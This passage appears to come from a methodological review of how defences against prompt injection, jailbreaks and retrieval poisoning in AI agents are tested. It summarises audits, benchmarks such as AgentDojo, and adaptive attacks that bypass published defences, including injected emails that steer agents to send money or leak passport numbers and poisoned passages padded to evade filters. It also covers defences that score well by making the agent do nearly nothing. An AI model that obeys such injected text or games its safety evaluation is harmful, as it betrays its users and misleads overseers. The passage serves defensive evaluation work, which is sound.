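- leakage of test data into the training data
- training on text that other models generated
- spurious correlations
- cutting inputs short to fit the model
- using one fixed or vague prompt for every model
- drawing conclusions about models that nobody tested
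- failing to identify the exact model

Every paper had at least one of these faults, fully or in part. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults that the reviewers judged at least likely to be present.

The finding that no paper was free of faults owes much to the last item on the list. In 62 of the 72 papers, the authors gave too little detail to identify the exact version of at least some of their models, and none of them mentioned the problem. One more line in an appendix could fix this. Evertz and colleagues tested how much results can differ between versions by giving models a secret key, telling them to protect it, and making 1,000 attempts per version to extract it. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against the next, which had the same product name. An evaluator who measured the unsecured baseline on the second version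 and the defended system on the first would credit a useless defence with preventing 71% of successful attacks.

Compressing a model can have a similar effect. In the same test, 18% of attempts succeeded against a full-precision copy of the open model CodeLlama, and 70% succeeded against a copy that stored each parameter in two bits.

Leakage of test data affected up to 47 papers, but for 27 of those the reviewers rated it only as likely, typically because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. In a controlled experiment, adding a fifth of the test data to the training data raised F1 scores by 0.08 to 0.11. Evertz and colleagues then looked for signs of real leakage in seven existing models by giving them the first halves of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from a public test set and asking for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even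 approximately. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can benefit from data it can't recite, but it shows that a fault an audit rates as likely may have had no effect on the paper's result.

The other two case studies concern shortened inputs and generated training data. Across three public collections, 49% of the functions with known security flaws were longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Eight of the 15 papers on detecting such flaws used at least one model that could process at most 512 tokens, so the flaw may have been in the part of the function that was cut off. In the last case study, a small code-writing model became steadily less stable over ten rounds of training, each using output from the previous round's model.

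Two of the fifteen reviewers rated each paper, at first without seeing each other's ratings. Their average agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which is unsurprising because many ratings concerned faults that a reader can only suspect. A more important limit is that the list of faults doesn't include missing false-positive rates, weak baselines or absent threat models, so the audit can't show whether the faults that Arp and colleagues found have since become rarer.

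### Missing false-positive rates and costs

Kumar and Sahaym recently examined 21 published evaluations of one kind of defence, which protects retrieval systems (where a language model looks up documents before it answers) against poisoned documents. They report that 12 of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the deployed operating point. Their table lists ten evaluations that clearly gave no such rate, eight that gave it, and three borderline cases: one gave a related error rate, one gave only the rate that the threshold was meant to produce, and one tested a defence that doesn't flag documents at all. The total of 12 must therefore include two of the borderline cases. Without them it would be ten, which is still almost half.

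Only one of the 21 evaluations reported a ranking measure such as AUC. At least 11 reported neither a ranking measure nor a false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how much legitimate material those defences would throw away.

The same audit found that some test sets contained clues to which documents were poisoned. In at least eight evaluations, the poisoned documents contained the target question word for word, and in five others they differed from clean documents in length or repetition. Six of the 21 papers came with too little information to classify their poisoned documents. In one test set, clean passages had exactly 100 words and poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so a program that only counted words could separate them with an AUC of 0.999. Kumar and Sahaym also tested how well detection works without such clues. For each entry in their table, they say whether it is based on the paper's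 text, its released code or their own measurement, so others can check the coding.

Broader surveys reach similar conclusions, but less precisely. Chu's survey of 116 papers on agent security says that most published evaluations lack false-positive rates but gives no count. Chu also classified the papers without a second reader to check the coding. The survey does give a count for one form of laboratory-only testing. None of the ten security benchmarks it examined includes attacks that persist between sessions, so an agent could score perfectly on all ten and still be vulnerable to the memory poisoning that Chu describes.

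*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) provides figures on overhead. It sorts 92 papers that propose or test defences for agents according to the measurements each paper reports.

| What the authors measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Security, utility, tokens used and delay | 18 (20%) |
| Mainly security and utility | 23 (25%) |
| Mainly security and computing cost | 15 (16%) |
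| Cost only in words or in theory | 36 (39%) |

The last group includes conceptual proposals that may have had nothing to measure yet. Without it, 18 of 56 papers, or about a third, have all four kinds of figure. Papers on attacks are no more complete. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 86 of them, and in 66 the main result was an attack success rate or a similar measure. Only 19 of those 66 also had a figure for utility under the same attack, and only 14 had one for the tokens or time the attack used.

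Comparing results across papers is harder still, because 93 of the 124 benchmarks and datasets in the attack papers appeared in only one paper. Two of the studies give the same average attack success rate, 84.30%, but the match is a coincidence because the rates count different events in different systems.

### Papers that measure several things at once

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) reviewed 151 works and found that different groups of researchers use different measures. Those who build detectors report accuracy and F1, those who study incident teams measure response speed and coordination, and those who model risk estimate resilience or the time an attacker needs. This division makes it harder for a company choosing a whole framework to find one paper that measures detection, response time, overhead and resilience together. Le selected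 and classified the works alone, so the grouping reflects one informed reader's judgment rather than a count.

The 18 papers with all four kinds of figure in Shahriar and colleagues' survey come closest, but that category doesn't require a false-positive rate or a recovery time. The survey's entries for three systems show what is still missing. IPIGuard, one of the 18, tracks how an agent's tool calls depend on one another to block prompt injection. The other two systems are from the group that focuses on security and computing cost. GuardAgent uses a second, reasoning agent to check an agent's behaviour, and MCP-Guard screens traffic between agents and their tools in several stages.

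| System | Security result | Delay | Tokens per task | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIGuard | attack success rate below 1% | 13.9 s | 14,605 | 67.7% |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% accuracy | 6.3 s | 6,116 | "moderate" |
| MCP-Guard | F1 up 23.4% | 0.46 s | cost "low" | "high" |

Shahriar and colleagues warn against ranking these systems because each ran on its own tasks and hardware. Judging even one of them would also require an unsecured baseline, the number of repeated runs, a threat model and a false-positive rate. The summary gives none of these for any of the three systems, nor does it give recovery times. The original papers may contain some of this information, but readers can't work it out from the figures in the table.

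If half of GuardAgent's test cases were attacks, for example, its accuracy of 81.4% could mean that it caught every attack but wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless cases, or that it raised no false alarms but missed 37% of the attacks. For IPIGuard, the most important missing figure is how many tasks the same agent completes with the defence off. If it completes 70%, the defence reduces utility very little. If it completes 90%, the defence makes the agent fail at about a quarter of the work it could otherwise do. Without a threat model, readers also can't tell whether the attackers who succeeded less than 1% of the time knew about the defence. Finding out how well it works against attackers who do know about it would require new attacks.

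## Tests against a fixed set of attacks, with an unsecured baseline

The most common controlled test of a defence uses attacks written in advance. Testers run the same system on the same tasks with the defence off and on. Done properly, this shows how many of these attacks the defence stops and how much useful work it prevents. Because the attacks don't change in response to the defence, the test can't show how the defence would do against an attacker who knows about it.

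### Four runs

Testers need a set of ordinary tasks, a set of attacks, and a way to check whether the user's task got done and whether the attacker reached the goal. They then run the system four times:

1. defence off, no attacks, to find the system's normal utility (*U*₀)
2. defence on, no attacks, to find its utility with the defence (*U*₁)
3. defence off, with attacks, to find how many of the attacks work at all (*A*₀)
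4. defence on, with attacks, to find how many still work (*A*₁)

Everything else stays the same, including the model version, instructions, tools and number of attempts. With 100 ordinary requests and the 100 attack emails from the earlier example, the email assistant's results might be as follows.

| | Framework off | Framework on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack: requests completed | 90% | 81% |
| Attack: attempts that succeed | 40% | 1% |

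The framework reduces attack success by *A*₀ − *A*₁, or 39 percentage points, and utility by *U*₀ − *U*₁, or 9 points. Relative to the baseline, it stops 97.5% of the attacks that would have worked and loses 10% of the work the assistant would have done. Readers need the baseline as well as the percentage, because a fall from 0.4% to 0.01% is also a 97.5% reduction.

The two runs with attacks can also measure utility under attack, the share of users' tasks that the system completes while an attack is present. This matters because some defences stop the whole task when they detect an attack. An outsider could then disable the assistant by sending it suspicious emails, even without stealing a file.

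### AgentDojo as a test environment

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test environment that many later studies use. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each simulation has its own data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, and tools that let an agent read or change that data.

A user task might be to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker's goal might be to send money to the attacker's account. The attack text is placed somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page, and the agent reads it while working on the user's task. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same simulation produces 629 attack scenarios from 97 user tasks and 27 goals. The attack success rate is the share of these scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal.

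Ordinary program code determines the outcome by examining the agent's answer and the data before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an attack that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even when it attempts it. One attack told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, largely because the agent often did only one of the two. A low attack success rate without any defence can therefore reflect the model's incompetence, and it may rise when the company upgrades its model.

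*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo to compare defences for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 50 | 58 |
| Detector that screens tool outputs | 41 | 21 | 8 |
| Marking outside text as data | 72 | 56 | 42 |
| Repeating the user's request | 86 | 67 | 28 |
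| Choosing tools in advance | 73 | 56 | 7 |
| Minimizer | 70 | 50 | 18 |
| Sanitizer | 74 | 69 | 0 |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58 | 59 | 0 |

The last three rows show the paper's own defences. The Minimizer is a language model that removes unnecessary information from the agent's requests to its tools, and the Sanitizer is a language model that removes suspicious instructions from what the tools return.

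Some of the differences are uncertain. Utility seems to fall by 9 points with the Sanitizer on, but the figures with and without it each have a reported spread of more than 5 points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three runs once the Sanitizer was on. The Sanitizer had deleted something the agent needed in only two of them. In the other seven, it had kept the necessary information and the agent made a mistake.

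Testers also have to measure the baseline themselves, because results for the same model vary between studies. Undefended GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 58% in this study, about 48% in the original one and 42% in *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), although all three used much the same kind of attack. Utility without attacks differs even more. In the original study no model completed more than 66% of the tasks, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 83%. Their version of AgentDojo had 949 attack scenarios instead of 629, and the model may also have changed. A new defence that leaves an attack success rate of 20% has stopped about half of the successful attacks if measured against the lowest of these baselines, and about two thirds if measured against the highest.

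### Cheap defences and single components

Repeating the user's request after each tool output takes one line of code and a few extra words per step. In the table, it halves the attack success rate with no measurable loss of utility. A new defence that needs extra models or months of training should at least do better than this. Marking outside text as data does worse in all three columns. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that repetition would work against an attacker who expects it, but it is still a useful point of comparison for other defences.

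Choosing tools in advance is another fairly simple defence. Before the agent reads any outside text, it decides which tools the task requires and gives up the rest. An agent that only has to summarise emails then cannot send one. This works well on AgentDojo because many user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something. In 17% of the original scenarios, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The defence would probably give less protection to a company whose staff mostly ask the assistant to send things.

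Most comparisons between defences are less clear than the one between repeating the request and marking outside text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) notes that defences with high utility under attack often also have high attack success rates, which makes it hard to tell which defence is better.

When a framework has several components, turning the whole framework on and off doesn't show which of them stop the attacks. The Minimizer and Sanitizer together have the same attack success rate as the Sanitizer alone, but their utility is 16 points lower. On this evidence, a company that already uses the Sanitizer should leave the Minimizer out. However, only a harder test could show whether the Minimizer helps against attacks that get past the Sanitizer, because the Sanitizer already stops every attack in this set.

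Removing one component at a time can also make useful components look unimportant. Suppose 40 attack emails succeed against the undefended assistant, 4 succeed with only the input filter, 4 with only the action check, and 1 with both. Removing either component from the pair lets three more attacks through, but removing both lets 39 more through. Testers can avoid this mistake by also running each component alone. The assistant has three automatic defences (the filter, the hardened model and the action check), so testers could run all eight combinations.

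### Utility compared with what?

A comparison with a weak model can hide a loss of utility. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a language model to ignore commands in the data it processes. Their developers had a judge model compare answers from the defended and undefended models with those of an older model, davinci-003. Both beat davinci-003 about equally often, so the developers concluded that the defences preserved utility.

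Jia and colleagues objected that similar win rates against a weak opponent don't show how well either model does its tasks. They compared the defended models directly with the undefended one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but this comparison still measures only relative utility. To measure absolute utility, they also scored all three models against known correct answers. The two benchmarks were OpenPromptInjection, which covers seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarising, and MMLU-PI, which has multiple-choice questions. Scores run from 0 to 1.

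| Model | Wins against undefended model | Utility, seven tasks | Utility, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

A defended model as good as the original would win about half of the direct comparisons, but StruQ and SecAlign both win well under half. Both also lose absolute utility, measured on tasks with known answers, on both benchmarks. SecAlign wins more comparisons than StruQ but has lower absolute scores, so which defence does more damage depends on the measure. The absolute scores matter more for a company that uses its model to sort mail.

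The fine-tuning made a standard fixed attack much less effective. On the seven tasks, the attacker's average score (how well the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's) fell from 0.52 to 0.03 with StruQ and to 0.06 with SecAlign. SecAlign also reduced the model's utility by about a quarter.

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some instructions priority over others. The same attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks, so the model was still vulnerable. They concluded that the training had preserved utility, because the model scored 0.71 and 0.73 on ordinary tasks. But they had no copy of the model without this training to use as an unsecured baseline. Their scores show that the model is useful, but not whether the training made it less useful or how many attacks it prevented.

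### Defences that work by doing nothing

In one independent experiment, a researcher fine-tuned small open models to resist injected commands by training them to prefer those of their own responses that didn't call the attacker's tool. The share of attacks that Mistral-Nemo resisted rose by 82 percentage points, but the model had learned to avoid the attacker's tool by hardly using tools at all. When the researcher removed the injected text from 89 of the prompts and ran them again, the trained model made a tool call on only 1 of them, compared with 65 before the training.

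Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, passed the same check. Its resistance to attacks rose from 22% to 84%, and it still acted on every clean prompt. In 73 of the 90 attacks it resisted, it called the tool that the user's task needed. The check shows that the model hadn't simply stopped acting, but not whether its actions were correct.

Comparing the proportional falls in utility and attack success helps to identify such cases. Suppose a defence refuses a random share *r* of all requests, whether or not they contain an attack. Utility falls from *U*₀ to (1 − *r*)*U*₀ and attack success from *A*₀ to (1 − *r*)*A*₀, so both fall by the same proportion. A defence that can tell attacks from ordinary work should reduce attack success by a clearly larger proportion than utility. Mistral-Nemo made only 1/65 as many tool calls on clean prompts as before, and inactivity on that scale would stop about 98% of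 attacks even if the defence could not recognise them.

The detector in the AgentDojo table passes this check, because it halves utility but removes about six sevenths of the successful attacks. On τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks for agents, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a detector of this kind reduced the attack success rate from 56% to zero, but also reduced utility without attacks from 52% to 7%. Refusing 87% of requests at random would have reduced utility by the same amount and left an attack success rate of about 7%. The detector did better than that, but the agent completed too few tasks to be useful.

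### Choosing the harmless inputs

Runs without attacks are only as informative as their harmless inputs. Jia and colleagues took theirs from the benchmarks they used to measure utility, with 100 samples from each of the seven tasks. They made the attacked versions by adding a prompt from another sample to each text. The added prompt had a known answer that differed from the correct answer to the user's task, so a program could tell which task the model had done. The resulting test set is varied, and its harmless and attacked inputs contain the same underlying texts. The researchers tested two detectors on this set and on the multiple-choice questions.

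| Detector | Benchmark | AUC | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Seven tasks | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Seven tasks | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Multiple choice | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

PromptGuard caught every attack, but only because it flagged nearly every sample. Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that a model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, raised no false alarms on the 900 harmless samples.

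A more recent test found the opposite problem with Attention Tracker. Geng and colleagues ran eight defences on 13 datasets, with and without attacks, using the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The system refused to answer any input that a detector flagged, so blocking harmless inputs reduced utility. The "template" attack combines several standard tricks, while the "plain" attack only states what the attacker wants. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

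| Defence | Utility, no attack | Attack success, template | Attack success, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 56% |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 4% | 11% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.58 | 7% | 4% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 37% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 50% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 26% |
| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 25% | 30% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 27% |

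Attention Tracker stopped every attack in these two sets but cut utility on harmless inputs from 0.74 to 0.15, with zero utility on several datasets. The two studies may have set it up differently, but their harmless inputs also differed. Geng and colleagues included long reports, collections of retrieved passages and program code. Length seems to matter for DataSentinel as well. It lowered utility only from 1.00 to 0.99 on questions about short texts, but from 1.00 to 0.08 on a task that involved finding a passage in a long document, a drop that tests using only short texts would have missed.

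The attacks need to be varied for the same reason. Without a defence, the template attack succeeds more often than the plain one, but the plain attack does better against five of the eight defences, probably because the template's standard tricks are easy to recognise.

For the email assistant, the best source of harmless inputs is the company's own mail, with the same mix of lengths, languages and attachments that the filter will meet. Testers should add a second group of harmless messages that resemble attacks:

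- a client's request to forward a document to the accounts department
- a security bulletin that describes a recent prompt-injection attack
- a manual written as a list of commands
- a message from a colleague that the user has explicitly told the assistant to act on

As the last example shows, it may not be possible to tell from the text alone whether an input is harmless. An email asking for a file is an attack if a stranger sent it to an assistant that was only supposed to summarise the inbox, but it is ordinary work if Anna sent it and the user said, "Do what Anna asks." The test set therefore has to include the user's request with each message.

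Testers should report false positives separately for the two groups, because the rates can differ as much as they did in Shire and Kim's study. An average would depend mostly on how many difficult messages the testers included.

### Clues and bugs in the test set

Kumar and Sahaym, whose audit found clues in test sets of poisoned documents, also measured how much filters rely on such clues. The best-known document-poisoning attack, PoisonedRAG, inserts passages that lead a model to give a false answer to a chosen question. Its published code puts that question, word for word, at the start of every poisoned passage. Genuine documents rarely contain the user's exact question, so a filter can detect the poisoned passages without examining the rest of their text.

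Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the passages and changed nothing else. Ninety-three percent of the shortened passages still appeared among the search results for their target question, so an attacker could make the same change and still have most passages retrieved. They then tested RAGuard, a published filter that uses a document's similarity to the query and how predictable its text is.

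In another experiment, the poisoned passages in a medical collection were all much shorter than the genuine documents, so they could be identified by their length. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to a normal length with shuffled words that added no meaning, and tested their own filter.

| Filter and poison | AUC | Miss rate as deployed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, question included | 0.953 | 19.1% | 6.5% |
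| RAGuard, question deleted | 0.758 | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| Own filter, short passages | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Own filter, padded passages | 0.953 | 98.6% | 0% |

RAGuard lost much of its ability to rank poisoned documents above clean ones. The paper's own filter still ranked them well, but almost all the poisoned documents now scored below its threshold. If the threshold had been reset to allow 5% false positives, the filter would have missed 32% of them.

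Kumar and Sahaym's filter missed the padded passages because it had learned that poison is short and treated the padding as evidence that a document was safe. When they removed document length from its inputs, its miss rate on these passages fell from 98.8% to 2.6% in a similar run. But this new version still relied on the question at the start of each passage. When the poisoned passages were padded and lacked that question, every version of the filter missed at least 99% of them.

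Very simple detectors could have revealed both clues in advance. A program that only checks whether a document contains the user's question caught all the original PoisonedRAG passages, with 2.5% false positives. Another that only measures length caught all the short medical passages, with no false positives.

The experiment has important limits. It used 40 test questions per collection and 21,000 to 34,000 documents, whereas studies in this field often use millions. In a larger collection, fewer of the poisoned passages without the question would appear in the search results. Kumar and Sahaym also tested their own reimplementation of RAGuard, so the original might behave differently. They ran the released code of two other filters, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, and deleting the question hardly affected either filter's results. On the same set of ten documents per question, TrustRAG removed 99.6%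 of the poison with the question and 98.0% without it. Both filters look for groups of similar documents, and PoisonedRAG inserts five similar passages per question. A careful attacker might avoid that similarity too.

Bugs in the test can also distort the baseline. Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark, counts an attack as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark's code added this tool to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen it. When they let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from 74% to 9%. Most of the attacks that a defence appeared to prevent on that benchmark had therefore succeeded only because of the bug.

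They found errors in AgentDojo too. Some attack texts replaced information that the user's task required, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. One check marked a task as failed if the agent sent the correct message and then an extra one. After corrections, the undefended agent's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%. Testers can catch such errors by reading a sample of failed runs to see whether the agent or the test was at fault.

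### What fixed sets are good for, and why they go stale

A fixed set takes little effort to run and tests every defence against the same attacks, so it is a good way to discard weak defences early. It is also useful for regression checks, which test whether a change has broken something that used to work. The company can rerun the whole set whenever it updates the model, rewrites the assistant's instructions or retrains the filter. If an attack that failed last month now succeeds, the update has probably opened a gap. Results should be compared scenario by scenario, because an update may stop five old attacks and let in five others, leaving the total unchanged.

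A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative with time. Developers tune their defences on public attacks, and detectors learn the wording. Models also change, which can leave the baseline success rate too low for a defence to show much improvement. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark, only 8.3% of the basic attacks and 3.8% of the supposedly stronger ones worked against undefended GPT-4o. InjecAgent also doesn't measure utility, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

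Once a simple defence stops every attack in a set, testers can't use that set to identify a better defence. With the Sanitizer, the attack success rate was zero on AgentDojo and τ-bench and at most 0.3% on InjecAgent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took these results as evidence both that the defence was good and that the benchmarks were too weak.

Testers can slow this decline by adding newly reported attacks, keeping some of the set private and retiring attacks that no longer work on an undefended system. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add tasks and attacks, because they thought it was easy to build a fragile defence against any particular attack. Even with regular updates, the attacks are not tailored to the defence under test. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that fixed benchmarks often greatly overestimate how well defences withstand adaptive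 attacks.

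## Tests against attackers who adapt to the defence

A rival who has bought the email assistant a company uses can study its filter and try messages until one gets through. Testers have to do the same first to find out how well the framework would resist such an attack. Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but it can't redesign its defences every time an employee leaves or a supplier publishes a manual.

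Tests of MELON, a defence for agents, show how much knowing the defence can help an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, because the user's request probably didn't prompt that call. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON on simulated tasks. Their automated attacker reached its goal in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of its design and code.

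### What the attacker can see

An attacker who knows the design may still see little of what happens inside the running system. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker sees | For the email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Full access ("white box") | The model's parameters and internal calculations | The company uses a filter that anyone can download |
| Scores ("black box" with scores) | The probabilities or scores behind each output | The filter returns its score with each decision |
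| Outputs only ("black box") | The final text or decision | The rival sees only whether the filter held the message back |

Scores help an attacker because they reveal partial progress. If a rewording lowers a message's score from 0.97 to 0.80, the filter still blocks it, but the attacker learns that the change helped. An attacker who sees only outputs can't tell the two attempts apart. The level of access can also differ between parts of a framework, for instance when a company combines a public filter with a model that only its developer can inspect.

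More access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, however. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini models with three automated attack methods. In one test on an undefended Gemini 2.0, the method that used only outputs succeeded 99.8% of the time, while the two that also used probabilities succeeded 66.2% and 74.8% of the time. Nasr and colleagues similarly found that methods requiring full access are still unreliable against language models, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Readers therefore can't judge how good an attack was from the words "white box" in a report, which describe only what the attacker could see.

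### Twelve published defences

In work that appeared in October 2025 and then at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model further, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some rely on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own evaluations. The researchers chose from four families of attack:

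- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from the results of its own attempts
- search, in which a language model keeps revising the most promising attempts
- people, who took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes

They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives the search method's results on AgentDojo for two of the four models tested. All figures are percentages, and the attack success rates are shares of scenarios. The search could make up to 800 queries in each scenario.

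| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
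| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

Spotlighting (marking outside text as data) and Prompt Sandwiching (repeating the user's request) are the two low-overhead defences from the previous section. Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rates against them rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attack to above 95% with the search. The 1% comes from a single combination, Spotlighting on a model that Meta had already hardened against prompt injection, where the search reached 99%. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded less often against the two defences, at 47% and 69%.

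The GPT-5 Mini columns also show how a fixed test can make a defence look more effective than it is. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so every product in the table could accurately report an attack success rate of zero. But the search found a working attack against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing utility. The researchers expect a larger budget to raise the success rate on this model, but Spotlighting may still hinder an attacker with a smaller budget.

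They also warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks with different attacks. Even within the table, small differences mean little, because the search ran once per scenario, its results vary widely between runs, and the Protect AI rows leave out some attacker goals. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut utility nearly in half.

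An adaptive attack can exploit the scoring as well as the defence, which can make the defence look worse than it is. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to earn a high score by repetition, without carrying out a real attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their apparently successful attacks by hand.

### Replaying old attacks and developing new ones

The Gemini study allows a closer comparison because Shi and colleagues used the same three methods in their fixed and adaptive tests. They simulated an agent whose conversation with a user contained a passport number. The attacker had to write a single text to make the agent send out the number in conversations the attacker had never seen. The attack success rate is the share of these unseen conversations in which the agent sent out the number.

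The fixed test used attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 with no defence and replayed them with each defence on. The adaptive test used new attacks developed with the defence already on. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attack methods.

| Defence | Replayed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
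| Paraphrasing outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after outside text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the outside text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting the attacks made them more successful against six of the eight defences and less successful against the other two. Shi and colleagues suspect that those two defences gave the automated methods confusing feedback, which made attacks harder to improve but did not make the system safer. A real attacker could go back to the older attack, so the improbable-text filter's figure should be at least 99.8%, not 75%. Testers should run both kinds of attack and report the higher result.

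The warning and the second classifier held up fairly well. The warning tells the model not to reveal private information, so it may also stop the agent from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues also think the warning and the classifiers probably work better in this simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action, than they would against a longer attack.

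### Retraining on the attacks

Developers can add successful attacks to a model's training data. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5, using thousands of attacks from its automated methods. The company then ran a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, which contained tools that the training had not covered and attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

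New attacks gave a much less favourable result. When the agent used email, which the training had covered, the best attack succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. When the agent used a calendar, which the training had not covered, the best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these tests.

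The choice of attack method mattered as much as the adaptation. The success rate of one of the three methods, which adds random-looking text, fell from 98.6% to zero on the calendar task. Testers who used only that method would have concluded that the training had solved the problem. All three methods had supplied examples for the training, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced attack success on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues present the combination of training and warning as better than either defence alone, but their figure for the warning alone (10.8%) comes from Gemini 2.0. To measure what the training adds, they would need to test the warning on a version of Gemini 2.5 without that training.

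Retraining a detector can also greatly increase false alarms. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that browse the web for a user. The attacker controlled a pop-up on a page the agent visited, knew how the defence worked and had up to ten attempts to improve each pop-up. The compromise rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's final action before any alarm, averaged about 92% across the defences.

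One detector, SnapGuard, had looked much better against the fixed pop-ups. It limited the compromise rate to 15.9% for agents that receive a screenshot and a list of page elements, and to 24.3% for agents that receive only a screenshot. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, and for agents that also receive the list, plain borders around the screenshots triggered this check on most pages. Adaptive attacks raised the compromise rates to 80.6% and 78.3%, respectively.

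Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. For agents that see only screenshots, this cut the compromise rate from 91.5% to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. For agents that also receive page elements, the compromise rate fell from 87.0% to 0%, and false alarms rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The retrained detector also wrongly flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from an older benchmark, on which the original had raised no false alarms.

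WARD seems to have learned to recognise pop-ups as much as attacks. The starting rates of 91.5% and 87.0% are the original detector's results on the fixed pages, so the retrained version was apparently tested on those pages too, rather than against a new attacker who knew about the retraining. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that retraining increased false alarms than that it improved security.

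### Rules enforced outside the model

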